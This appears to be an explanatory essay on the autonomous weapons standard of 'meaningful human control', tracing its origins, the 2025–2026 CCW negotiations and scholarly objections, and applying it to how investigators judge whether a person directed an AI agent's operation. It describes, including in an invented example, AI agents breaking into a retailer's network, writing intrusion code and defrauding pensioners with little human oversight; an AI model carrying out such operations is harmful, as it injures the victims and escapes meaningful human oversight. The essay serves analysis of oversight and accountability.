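# Meaningful human control: using the autonomous weapons standard to judge whether a person still directs an AI agent's operation

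## Where the idea of meaningful human control comes from

Meaningful human control is a standard for judging how far a person directs what a weapon does. Diplomats, campaigners, lawyers and philosophers have argued over it since 2013, mostly with machines in mind that pick their own targets in war. A similar question now comes up in civilian life when an AI agent, which is software that works through a long task with little supervision, breaks into a company's network or defrauds a few hundred pensioners. A prosecutor wants to know whether a person directed the operation or the system acted by itself before naming a defendant. The company that runs the model wants to know too, because it may have to choose between closing a customer's account and repairing its own product. Both could draw on the long debate about what counts as control and what only looks like it. But the standard was designed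 for weapons, and how much of that debate they can use depends on the reasons behind the standard.

### Weapons that pick their own targets

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes how such weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar signature, and it fires when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. That person does not choose which object will set it off, and probably will not know when or where that will happen.

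None of this requires artificial intelligence. On the ICRC's account a landmine qualifies, and so do the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles. A missile that steers itself towards a target somebody has already chosen does not qualify, and neither does software that only helps a commander decide. Autonomy counts when it sits in what the weapons debate calls the "critical functions": identifying targets, selecting them and applying force to them. (The lists vary a little. In 2014 the ICRC's version was acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking.)

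The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input after activation, even if an operator can override it, as DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). According to the ICRC, operators watch almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time, and militaries mostly aim them at objects such as missiles, radars and warships, with mines as the exception.

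Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon officials, doubt that a yes-or-no definition of autonomous weapons is worth having. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026), they argue that autonomy is a matter of degree and depends on how people choose to use a weapon as well as on the technology. They also point out that the negotiators in Geneva have only recently agreed on how to characterise these weapons and have yet to define them.

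### In, on and out of the loop

Before 2013, a person's role in using a weapon was usually described by their position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which the weapon finds a target and fires. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, contains the standard definitions. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon fires only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human *out of* the loop, it selects targets and fires without human input or interaction.

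The labels are useful, and AI companies and their critics still use them, but they describe only a person's position relative to the loop, not what the person does there. Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon as "fully autonomous" if somebody was nominally on the loop but supervised so little that the weapon was effectively out of it. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons, conceded much the same that year, saying that oversight would not work if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". So people on opposite sides of the debate over a ban already accepted that a person could be present without providing real oversight.

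Official US terms did not match the labels "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop." Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) explains that the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of it. The phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in US policy at all, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published before the Pentagon revised its directive in 2023.

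### How Article 36 coined the phrase

Article 36 is a British campaign group that works on the law of weapons and shares its name with the treaty provision that requires states to review the legality of new ones. In early 2013 it complained about the British government's position on human control of weapons. On 26 March that year a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence had taken a different line in its 2011 doctrine. It described an unmanned aircraft that looks for a certain type of target and reports to a supervisor, and said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. The ministry thought this would be "entirely legal" provided the controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles.

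Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) was the group's reply. It was published on 23 April, the day the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London (Article 36, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, 2013). The group asked the UK government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and to explain what that meant. It argued that a bare promise of human control rules out very little. Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, Article 36 wrote, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". Anyone investigating an AI agent faces the same problem, because somebody always typed the first instruction.

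The group named three requirements at that stage. The people planning an attack must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings, the mission's objectives and the weapon's effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must answer for the outcome.

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control". The term "human control" was already in use. A group of experts had warned of its loss in a 2010 statement from Berlin, and the Pentagon used the words in its 2012 directive. Article 36 added the adjective "meaningful" and the object "individual attacks". Within about a year, UNIDIR noticed that people were repeating the phrase without "individual attacks",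 so a speaker might mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. These demands are quite different, because a general can control a weapon, by deciding where it goes and who may use it, without knowing what it is about to hit.

### Two premises

Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, set out the fullest version of the idea in a background paper for diplomats meeting in Geneva in April 2016. He based the requirement on two premises. The first is that nearly everybody finds it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who just presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising control in any substantive sense.

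Neither is very controversial. In *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (November 2013), the group had told delegates that no state was likely to defend a weapon that roams at will and kills without reporting back. The same memo illustrates the button with an operator who presses it every time a light comes on and has no other information. That operator is in the loop by anyone's definition and could veto every shot.

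Together, the premises establish that some human control is necessary and that it must be substantial. They do not settle how much is enough, or how far away in time and distance the person may be, so whether most real weapons meet the standard remains open to argument. One example is the sensor-fused munition, which Article 36 used as its test case. A commander sets a search area shortly before launch, and the weapon strikes the first object there whose readings match its programming, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. The commander does not choose which object that is, and a tractor or a school bus might match. But the commander did choose the area and the moment, and may have had a fair idea of what was in the area if it was small and the wait was short.

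### The argument from the laws of war

Moyes also had a legal argument, and it does more work than the premises do. International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Many of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The argument in the 2016 paper for Article 36 goes roughly as follows:

1. IHL places duties on people and not on machines. A weapon that reacts to the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is not applying a legal rule. It is running a process, which a commander should have taken into account when judging whether the attack was lawful. Moyes quotes the law professor Marco Sassòli, who told an ICRC meeting in 2014 that "only human beings are addressees" of this law.

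2. Article 57 of the Protocol requires certain judgements from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must verify the objective, choose the means and method, and hold back or cancel the attack in some circumstances. By step 1, "those" are human beings.

3. The judgements concern particulars. An attack must be directed at a specific military objective (Article 51), and an object counts as one only if attacking it offers a military advantage at the time (Article 52). The people deciding must also weigh that advantage against the civilian harm they expect.

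4. So a person has to judge each attack. A machine may not go on from one attack to the next, or set itself a new military objective, until a person has done so.

5. The judgement is idle unless the person can act on it, and acting on it takes some form of control.

The last step explains why the group uses the word "control" when others, including the Pentagon, prefer "judgment". Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) describes control as the mechanism through which a person's judgement affects how the machine works.

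Better technology does not weaken Moyes's argument, because even if a weapon classified every target correctly, nobody would have made the judgement the Protocol requires. In 2012, Human Rights Watch had rested much of its case on the claim that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, which gets weaker whenever the technology improves.

The ICRC similarly argues that the law can only work through what people decide and do, because states and armed groups are abstract entities. It holds that the decision to launch a weapon is always a human one, even when the weapon's makers speak of it "deciding". By that reasoning alone, every autonomous weapon would be under human control, since somebody activated it. The ICRC avoids this conclusion by requiring the commander to meet the whole duty when activating the weapon. The commander must assess in advance every strike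 the weapon might make, across the entire area and period in which it is active, and the ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on targets and surroundings.

The British doctrine writers read the same law and came to the opposite conclusion, and no article of the Protocol explicitly says that a person must approve each target. The advocacy group Article 36 conceded this in 2013, which is why it wanted a new treaty. Moyes also shares the worry that militaries will read "an attack" ever more broadly until one judgement covers a whole campaign. The argument makes a strong case about who has to judge, but a noticeably weaker one about how often they have to do so.

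### Four elements and an open adjective

Having argued that control must be substantial, Moyes proposed four elements that contribute to it:

- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** The user can expect it to respond in certain ways, it is not prone to failure and fails harmlessly when it does, and the people who use it in practice can understand how it works.
- **Accurate information for the user.** The user knows what outcome to seek and what to avoid, how the technology behaves, and what is present in the place where it will operate.
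- **Timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention.** A person chooses to activate the technology while the information is still good, and somebody can stop it if it is going to run for long.
- **Accountability to a certain standard.** The commander answers for the attack, and so do the people who produced and maintained the technology and supplied the information.

Unlike the 2013 list, this one includes the qualities of the technology itself and the chance to step in after the start. Article 36 treats each element as a matter of degree, and judges whether control is sufficient by considering them all together. The elements also interact. Predictability depends on both the machine and its surroundings, so a system that behaves as expected on the open sea may surprise its user in a city.

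Moyes wrote a companion paper for the same meeting with Heather Roff, a political scientist. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016) first presents the elements as an account of human control over technology in general, then applies them to the use of force. Moyes and Roff acknowledge that the general account leaves much open. For example, "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm it could do.

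When critics complained that "meaningful" was vague, Moyes replied that the vagueness was intentional. States still have to say what form of control they require, and they would have to do so even if the word were "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary". Moyes also suspected that some diplomats disliked the formula because states had not come up with it themselves. Article 36 chose "meaningful" because it is general, follows from a principle rather than a desired result, and suggests human meaning, whereas the alternatives sound administrative. In an earlier memo, from May 2014, the group gave perhaps the clearest explanation of the word, writing that control must be "meaningful not formulaic".

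The group says it always offered the phrase to structure a debate, not to settle it. UNIDIR treated it the same way, and added that a legal standard can contain undefined terms, as IHL does with "unnecessary suffering". These papers give an investigator a set of questions and a strong warning against accepting a button press as proof of human control, but they don't set a threshold for how much control is enough.

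### AI agents and delegated operations

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with or without a person's approval at each step. A person states the goal, and the model writes out a next step, such as a command to run or an email to send. A program around the model carries out that step and returns the result, and the model then writes another. This cycle repeats for minutes or days. The *user* is the person who sets the agent to work, whether or not they supervise it afterwards. The *provider* is the company that runs the model and can see or cut off its activity. An *approval point* is a point where the work stops and waits for a person's decision.

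A *delegated operation* is a course of action that a person starts and an AI agent largely carries out. Suppose a user tells an agent to get a retailer's customer records. The agent surveys the retailer's systems, picks a neglected server, writes the code to break in and finds the database. It then asks whether to copy the records, and the user types "yes". This example is invented, though providers have reported broadly similar operations. The user chose the retailer and the records, and the agent chose nearly everything about how to get them. The user was in the loop for the copying but out of it for the break-in, so any single label for the whole operation would mislead. The chat log alone may not show whether the user considered the decision before typing "yes" or approved it without thought, like someone just pressing a fire button.

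The comparison with weapons is inexact in places. Engineers fix a munition's target profile in advance as a set of measurements, while a user's goal is usually a sentence or two that the agent has to interpret as it works. Article 36 told delegates in 2013 that civilian uses of autonomy were not its concern, and Horowitz and Kahn think the debates over autonomous weapons and the safety of advanced AI concern different problems. But Roff and Moyes meant their elements to describe control over technology generally, and "machine" in their paper includes software and artificial agents. The elements therefore have a better claim to apply here than the legal argument does, since no treaty requires a fraudster to verify the objective.

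An investigator has to establish *direction*, meaning that a person's decisions shaped what the operation did, whether or not the person's aims were lawful. This is a finding of fact about a past operation, whereas the diplomats in Geneva have mostly been asking how much control a commander ought to have before a weapon goes into use.

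## What governments have agreed about human control of weapons

The diplomats in Geneva work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty to which states add a separate protocol for each type of weapon they want to restrict. It has 128 member states, and a protocol binds only those that join it. The usual precedent is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before any army had used them, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Members decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision. Any agreed wording on human control therefore had to be acceptable to Russia, Israel and the United States as well as to Austria and Pakistan.

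### From responsibility to control

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that in 2013 the members asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and then a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every member, took over.

The group agreed on responsibility well before it agreed on control. Its 2018 report included the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report*. The members repeated this in 2019 in a set of eleven guiding principles, although they still had not agreed on a definition of the weapons, as CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) pointed out. Responsibility is easier to agree on because a government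 can hold a commander responsible for a weapon the commander could not steer. The closest the 2019 principles came to control was a passage on "human-machine interaction", which could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life.

In its 2023 report, the group went further and agreed that control was needed to uphold the law, but did not specify whose control. It also recommended limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation where necessary. That November, the members told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature (United Nations, 2025). This allowed states to work on the same document whether or not they wanted a treaty.

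The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. In the version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the central sentence says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of the weapons within international law. Delegates had debated what that phrase meant at a session three months earlier, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). At the same session, 42 states declared the draft ready for treaty negotiations.

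### The American test

The United States uses its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, requires weapons designers to let commanders and operators exercise that judgment. In a 2018 working paper for the expert group, US diplomats explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level differs between weapons, battlefields and even functions of the same weapon. They added that a commander can exercise judgment without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

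The Pentagon kept the phrase when it reissued the directive in January 2023. The directive may have changed since then, so anyone citing it about a later event would need to check which version was in force.

In practice, the American test depends mostly on the decision to use the weapon. A commander who thinks carefully before launch but can do nothing afterwards may well pass it, though several governments in Geneva would want to know more before accepting that the commander had control.

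### Why the word order mattered

In the last week of the talks, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the Chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". With this change, "human" would apply only to "judgement" instead of to both nouns. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one afternoon's debate, shows why delegates cared about the change.

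Israel supported the swap. Its delegate said that presenting "human judgment and control" as a single concept encourages people to read it as ongoing human control over the weapon's operation, when a person might exercise judgement through the system's design, its operating limits or the decision to activate it. The British delegate made a different argument, that the judgement must be human but some of the controls need not be, because armed forces also control their weapons through rules, governance and technical restrictions.

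Pakistan's delegate saw this as the danger, arguing that people set the area, the duration and the target profile, and that leaving "human" off "control" suggests that "a machine could control itself". Norway's delegate considered even the old phrase a major concession, but would accept the new word order if the surrounding paragraphs still described what people had to do. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states that week to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, warning that anything less would undo 12 years of discussion.

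A harder dispute was over when people must exercise control. The Chair's draft allowed them to do so "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the attack would be lawful. Norway objected that a decision before launch would then always be enough, even though Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care and therefore a new assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan's delegate added that a state could meet the requirement by making the determination in good faith, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. The delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from the capacity to act.

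Ireland proposed that people must "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore's delegate replied that this was impossible in air defence, where an incoming missile leaves too few seconds for anyone to intervene usefully. Norway answered that the wording did not demand constant control, only that somebody be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law calls for one. Norway's reading seems right, though it helps less with Singapore's example, because the only usable moment for a weapon that finishes in seconds is before launch.

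The ICRC took a position between the two sides. Its delegate agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. The ICRC reads the law as requiring people to control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, meaning they can anticipate, direct and limit those effects.

The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September and kept the new word order. The following week, the Chair told a preparatory meeting that the report included a requirement of control and human judgement and specified how people exercise them. Austria's delegate told the same meeting that the result was "quite below our expectations" because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had been lost, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting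 Parties*.

### The five measures and what became of them

The December 2025 draft listed five measures that states should use to ensure human judgement and control. Three are clearly in the adopted report in some form, one very probably is, and one is not there as a separate measure. As the Chair deleted text, the list moved from paragraph 38 early in the final week to 37 on the Thursday and 36 on the Friday evening. "Paragraph 36" may therefore mean the list or the general sentence on control, depending on the date of the draft.

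1. *A responsible chain of command and control.* The December wording also required a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly those affected by the weapon's identifying, selecting and engaging functions. Israel wanted only the chain of command to remain. The adopted report calls for operation under responsible human command and control, as 日本時事新聞 summarises it.

2. *Effects that the people responsible can anticipate and control.* They were to do this partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon could undertake by itself. The number of engagements dropped out before the final week's debate, and Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it back. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered it, but argued that a cap on engagements before somebody has to reauthorise the weapon is a very practical way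 to keep it in line with the commander's intent. In the Japanese summary of the adopted measures, scale, target types, duration and area all appear, and the number of engagements does not.

3. *No significant change to the mission parameters by the system without human intervention.* The December draft mentioned real-time machine learning as one way such a change might happen. A later version allowed a change if a human "executed or authorized" it, and Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL. Some version was still there a few hours before adoption, because Turkey's delegate put on record a reading of paragraph 36D. On that reading, a weapon may still act autonomously within parameters that a person authorised beforehand, for instance to navigate or protect itself (United Nations transcript).

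4. *Deactivation.* States were to ensure that somebody could deactivate the weapon in a timely manner, or that it could destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. This survived, but the duty to make stopping or neutralising possible now applies only as far as feasible.

5. *A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.* By the final week this had gone as a separate measure, leaving geographical scope as one of the limits under the second. The ICRC asked states to restore a restriction to "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature, whereas a house becomes a military objective only while soldiers use it, and a weapon that strikes later may hit a house that is civilian again.

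The Chair also softened a paragraph on understanding. In December, the paragraph required states to ensure that commanders and operators *understood* the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair explained on the Thursday of the final week that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised paragraph required instead that people *can* understand these things. The new wording is less useful to anyone who wants to establish what a particular commander knew. The adopted report does call for measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it rules out transferring responsibility to machines.

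The report's definition of the weapons, in paragraph 25, is close to the usual one but covers only systems capable of killing (quoted in Aurel Sari, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack decide the timing and choose either the specific target or a specific group of targets, such as a formation they have identified. But the Chair stated for the record that a weapon remains within the definition if people name only a class of target and the weapon selects which objects in that class to strike.

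Sari argues that the definition leaves important questions open. In a network of sensors, analytical software and launchers, one component may find a target and another may validate it, and these roles can change during an operation. People may therefore be unable to tell in advance which combination of components will count as the autonomous weapon.

### Requirements or a menu

States agreed on the measures but not on whether they were mandatory. Israel's delegate called them "practical tools" for use in specific circumstances and said that South Korea and the United States saw them the same way. Canada denied that they were existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh worried that expressions such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options, and the ICRC insisted that all the measures are necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. Pakistan's delegate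 said that if states could not make the list mandatory, they should at least not make it optional. Norway called the Chair's opening line "quite clever" because it made the list neither mandatory nor optional.

Turkey went further in a statement just before adoption. It joined the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey reads "must" in the text as restating the obligations each state already has. For Turkey, these do not include the duties in Additional Protocol I, which it has not joined.

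The ICRC also says that it is asking for no new standard, so the two sides disagree about what existing law requires. The ICRC holds that IHL already obliges people to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects in each attack. If so, the measures are a minimum, and a state that skips one should explain why. In Israel's view, the law requires a lawful outcome but lets states choose the means, so a missing measure proves little by itself.

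A government can endorse human control while committing itself to little, as Russia has. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate called human control over the functioning of these weapons an important element in complying with international humanitarian law. But the delegate added that states should decide the "specific forms and methods of such control" for themselves, and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions.

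In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued for a nonbinding document because states could revise it as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. The US also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

Supporters of a treaty answer that guidance leaves too much to each government. Austria's delegate warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine international law. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban weapons that target people directly, as ICRC (2026) proposed before the final session, and weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. The September report contains neither ban. According to the ICRC, the ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but did not reach the final text.

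### The Review Conference of November 2026

By the autumn most governments wanted to start negotiating. On 29 October a UN General Assembly committee, which decides by majority, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. Halfway through the Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The proposals ranged from a draft protocol within a year, backed by Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states, to an American plan for a nonbinding text by the end of 2029.

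The conference failed to adopt its agenda. Løvold (2026) describes the last night of drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the promise of a protocol, then offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", leaving its legal force open. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 on Saturday morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

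The members formally endorsed the September elements and gave the expert group two more years, with ten days of meetings a year, to turn them into an instrument that specifies how IHL applies to the weapons and how to implement it. In 2028 the group is to recommend whether members should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Løvold, who plainly favors a treaty, says this process gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules. That is hard to dispute, since the group has to agree its report by consensus, but the mandate to write the instrument goes a step beyond the earlier one to collect its elements.

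An assessor can therefore cite a list of factors that governments on both sides of the treaty dispute accepted as relevant to control, including who was in command, what limits they set, whether the system could change its own task and whether anyone could stop it. The list has no thresholds. The ICRC's delegate defended the measures as a minimum but acknowledged that they set no maximum on the area in which a weapon may operate or how long it may do so. An assessor who finds that a person had enough control, or too little, has to justify that finding separately. Outside armed conflict, the list has at most persuasive value.

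## Objections to the standard and to borrowing it

The lack of thresholds is also the oldest complaint about meaningful human control. In 2014 UNIDIR called "meaningful" an inherently subjective word, because people attach different meanings to the same facts. This is a bigger problem for investigators than for diplomats, because states can sign a vague sentence and argue about it for years, while somebody deciding whether to charge a user has to apply it to the case at hand.

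### Vagueness

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof imagines three states that all support the principle. One wants a person in the loop for every action, another accepts a person on the loop, and the third thinks the original programming is enough control. All three could vote for the same text and then field very different weapons.

Adding detail to the standard shifts this argument to the new wording without ending it. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a working paper for the think tank CNAS, names three essential components: people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have sufficient information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful; and good design, testing and training give them effective control over its use. Crootof expects states that accept this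 list to start arguing about what "informed" and "sufficient" mean.

Article 36 answers that any other adjective would need the same work. That is a good defence of the word "meaningful" but a weaker defence of the idea, because governments still have not done the work. Crootof argues that vagueness helps states to agree. They accepted a right to life first and argued about abortion and capital punishment afterwards. The ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons similarly settles the extreme cases and leaves room for honest disagreement about the cases in between. Campaigners once argued that this ban already covered anti-personnel landmines, and the United States replied that mines which deactivate themselves were not inherently unlawful.

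Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) have a better reply, in a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who want limits on such weapons. They define "meaningful" by the reasons for wanting control: autonomous weapons could not comply with the laws of war, nobody would answer for what they did, and killing by machine offends human dignity. Control is perfunctory if it addresses none of these concerns. An assessor then knows what to look for, though this approach does not produce a number.

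The objection still applies to a wide grey area between two clear cases. Crootof has little doubt that a trained, informed person who approves every action is in control, or that Article 36's button-presser is not. Crootof lists cyber conflict among the hard cases, and it is the one closest to the work of AI agents. Waiting for a person to approve every action there would be "a dangerous impediment", and Crootof asks whether cyberspace needs its own standard.

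Some military lawyers object that the standard is clear enough but redundant. According to the Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, the laws of war already require commanders to gather information about the target and the weapon's effects, so listing this as an element of control adds nothing. That may be right about war, but it is not a reason against borrowing the list for civilian operations, which those laws do not cover. Criminal law does have its own tests of intention and causation, however, and the borrowed criteria should not duplicate them.

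### Weapons that already fall short

A strict definition of control can also rule out weapons that hardly anybody objects to. In 2014 ICRAC proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", take an active mental part in the attack with time to deliberate, and be able to call it off quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without perfect awareness of the target area "since at least the invention of the catapult", and that a person who throws a rock cannot call it back.

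Their modern examples are harder to dismiss. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide, knows only what sensors and computers report, and relies on another computer to guide the missile. At least 30 countries own defensive systems that can fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a person pressing a button for each one. People control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, switching them on, and watching in case they need to switch them off. Horowitz and Scharre argue that if none of this counts as meaningful control, then meaningful control has rarely existed in war, and we can learn little from its absence about what is new in autonomous weapons.

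Crootof adds that too strict a standard could lead to more deaths. A commander choosing between a precision-guided munition and a piloted bomber might pick the bomber because it keeps a person closer to the attack, even where the munition would endanger fewer civilians and fewer soldiers. Crootof therefore wants the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to set a minimum, so that no definition of control may increase the risk to civilians or soldiers.

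These arguments defeat ICRAC's conditions, at least as a rule for every attack. They are much weaker against Article 36's position. Horowitz and Scharre prefer its demand for "adequate" information to ICRAC's wording, and Article 36 saw a possible need for human intervention only when a system operates for a long time.

The rock example is also useful for AI agents. The thrower cannot stop the rock but has chosen where it goes, so being unable to stop something does not prove a lack of control. A user who gives an agent exact instructions for a five-minute job is in much the same position. The comparison fails when the user gives the agent a broad goal and a week to pursue it, because the agent then makes choices along the way and a rock does not.

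### Control spread over many people

Merel Ekelhof, who interviewed or talked with more than 50 practitioners about how armed forces choose and strike targets, thinks the debate has been looking at the wrong person. A post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), follows the pilot of an F-16 sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. It goes roughly like this:

1. Before take-off, the pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians, and a recommended type and number of bombs. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target.
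2. The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound. The weather hides the target, so the pilot relies on the aircraft's systems and on the earlier checks.
3. A computer suggests when to release. The pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates by satellite signals.

The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law, and so looks much like Article 36's button-presser. Ekelhof accepts that one could argue either way about whether the pilot has meaningful control, since the pilot does expect a particular effect on a known target, but thinks this is the wrong question. Several people had already made the decisions that mattered, and some of them approved the target before anyone had considered which weapon to use. Ekelhof calls this "distributed control" and would ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls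 its critical targeting decisions. Ekelhof's journal article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), likewise concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

Defenders of the standard say it always allowed for this. One of Moyes's collaborators, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, points out that Moyes's earliest version did not require physical control of the weapon, and that later versions included the "systems, processes, and doctrines" people use to manage war. In a 2016 paper, Article 36 accepts that the necessary information may come from many people and machines, but adds that an understanding of the aim, the technology and the setting must come together at some point so that somebody can make an informed judgement.

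That condition seems right, and Ekelhof's example meets it, because the commander had the staff's work when approving the target. If the lawyer had checked one thing and the planner another, and nobody had put the two together, it would be hard to tell distributed control from no control. Ekelhof is still right to look beyond the person operating the weapon. Suppose one member of a gang picks the victims, another runs the AI agent and a third moves the money. An investigator who studies only the person running the agent would miss the one who picks the victims, whose role is closer to the commander's.

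People made nearly all the choices on the F-16 mission, and machines mostly navigated. In a delegated operation, an AI agent can do both the planner's job and the pilot's, so showing that many steps led up to the harm does not show that people took them.

### Practice that lowers the standard

Ekelhof, like Horowitz and Scharre, treats current military practice as a fair guide to what control looks like. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts dispute this in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems and studied in detail the role of operators in several disasters, including the downing of Iran Air flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 in 2020. They also examined the American Patriot system, which Horowitz and Scharre mention in a footnote because it shot down two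 friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing the pilots.

Bode and Watts conclude that human control has become meaningless in some targeting decisions, in two senses. Operators cannot really deliberate, because the systems work too fast and the tasks are too complex. Operators have also moved from active control to passive supervision as machines have taken over one function after another, leaving them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

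Bode and Watts' larger claim is that decades of using air defence systems have led governments to accept a small role for the operator as appropriate, although no government has said so. By one count, at least 89 militaries use these systems, and few people object. The armed forces have been settling by habit what control should mean, while diplomats in Geneva are still debating it.

An unspoken norm is difficult to prove, and Bode and Watts infer this one from how states build and use the systems. All the cases they examine in detail are failures, which show how control breaks down but not how often. Even so, these cases make it hard to rely on Horowitz and Scharre's observation that the systems have operated for decades without raising serious questions. A lack of complaints may only mean that people have got used to the systems.

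The argument is no reason to abandon the standard. Bode and Watts want it in a treaty, with three conditions for the operator at the moment of use. Operators must understand how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's proposals instead of over-trusting them. Bode and Watts consider control at that moment decisive, so they disagree with Ekelhof. The two views are compatible if one asks both about responsibility across the whole organisation and about what the last person could do to prevent a mistake.

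Similar habits could form around AI agents. If most users let their agents run unwatched, an investigator may learn that a suspect supervised as much as other users do, but this would not show whether the suspect directed the operation.

### People who only take the blame

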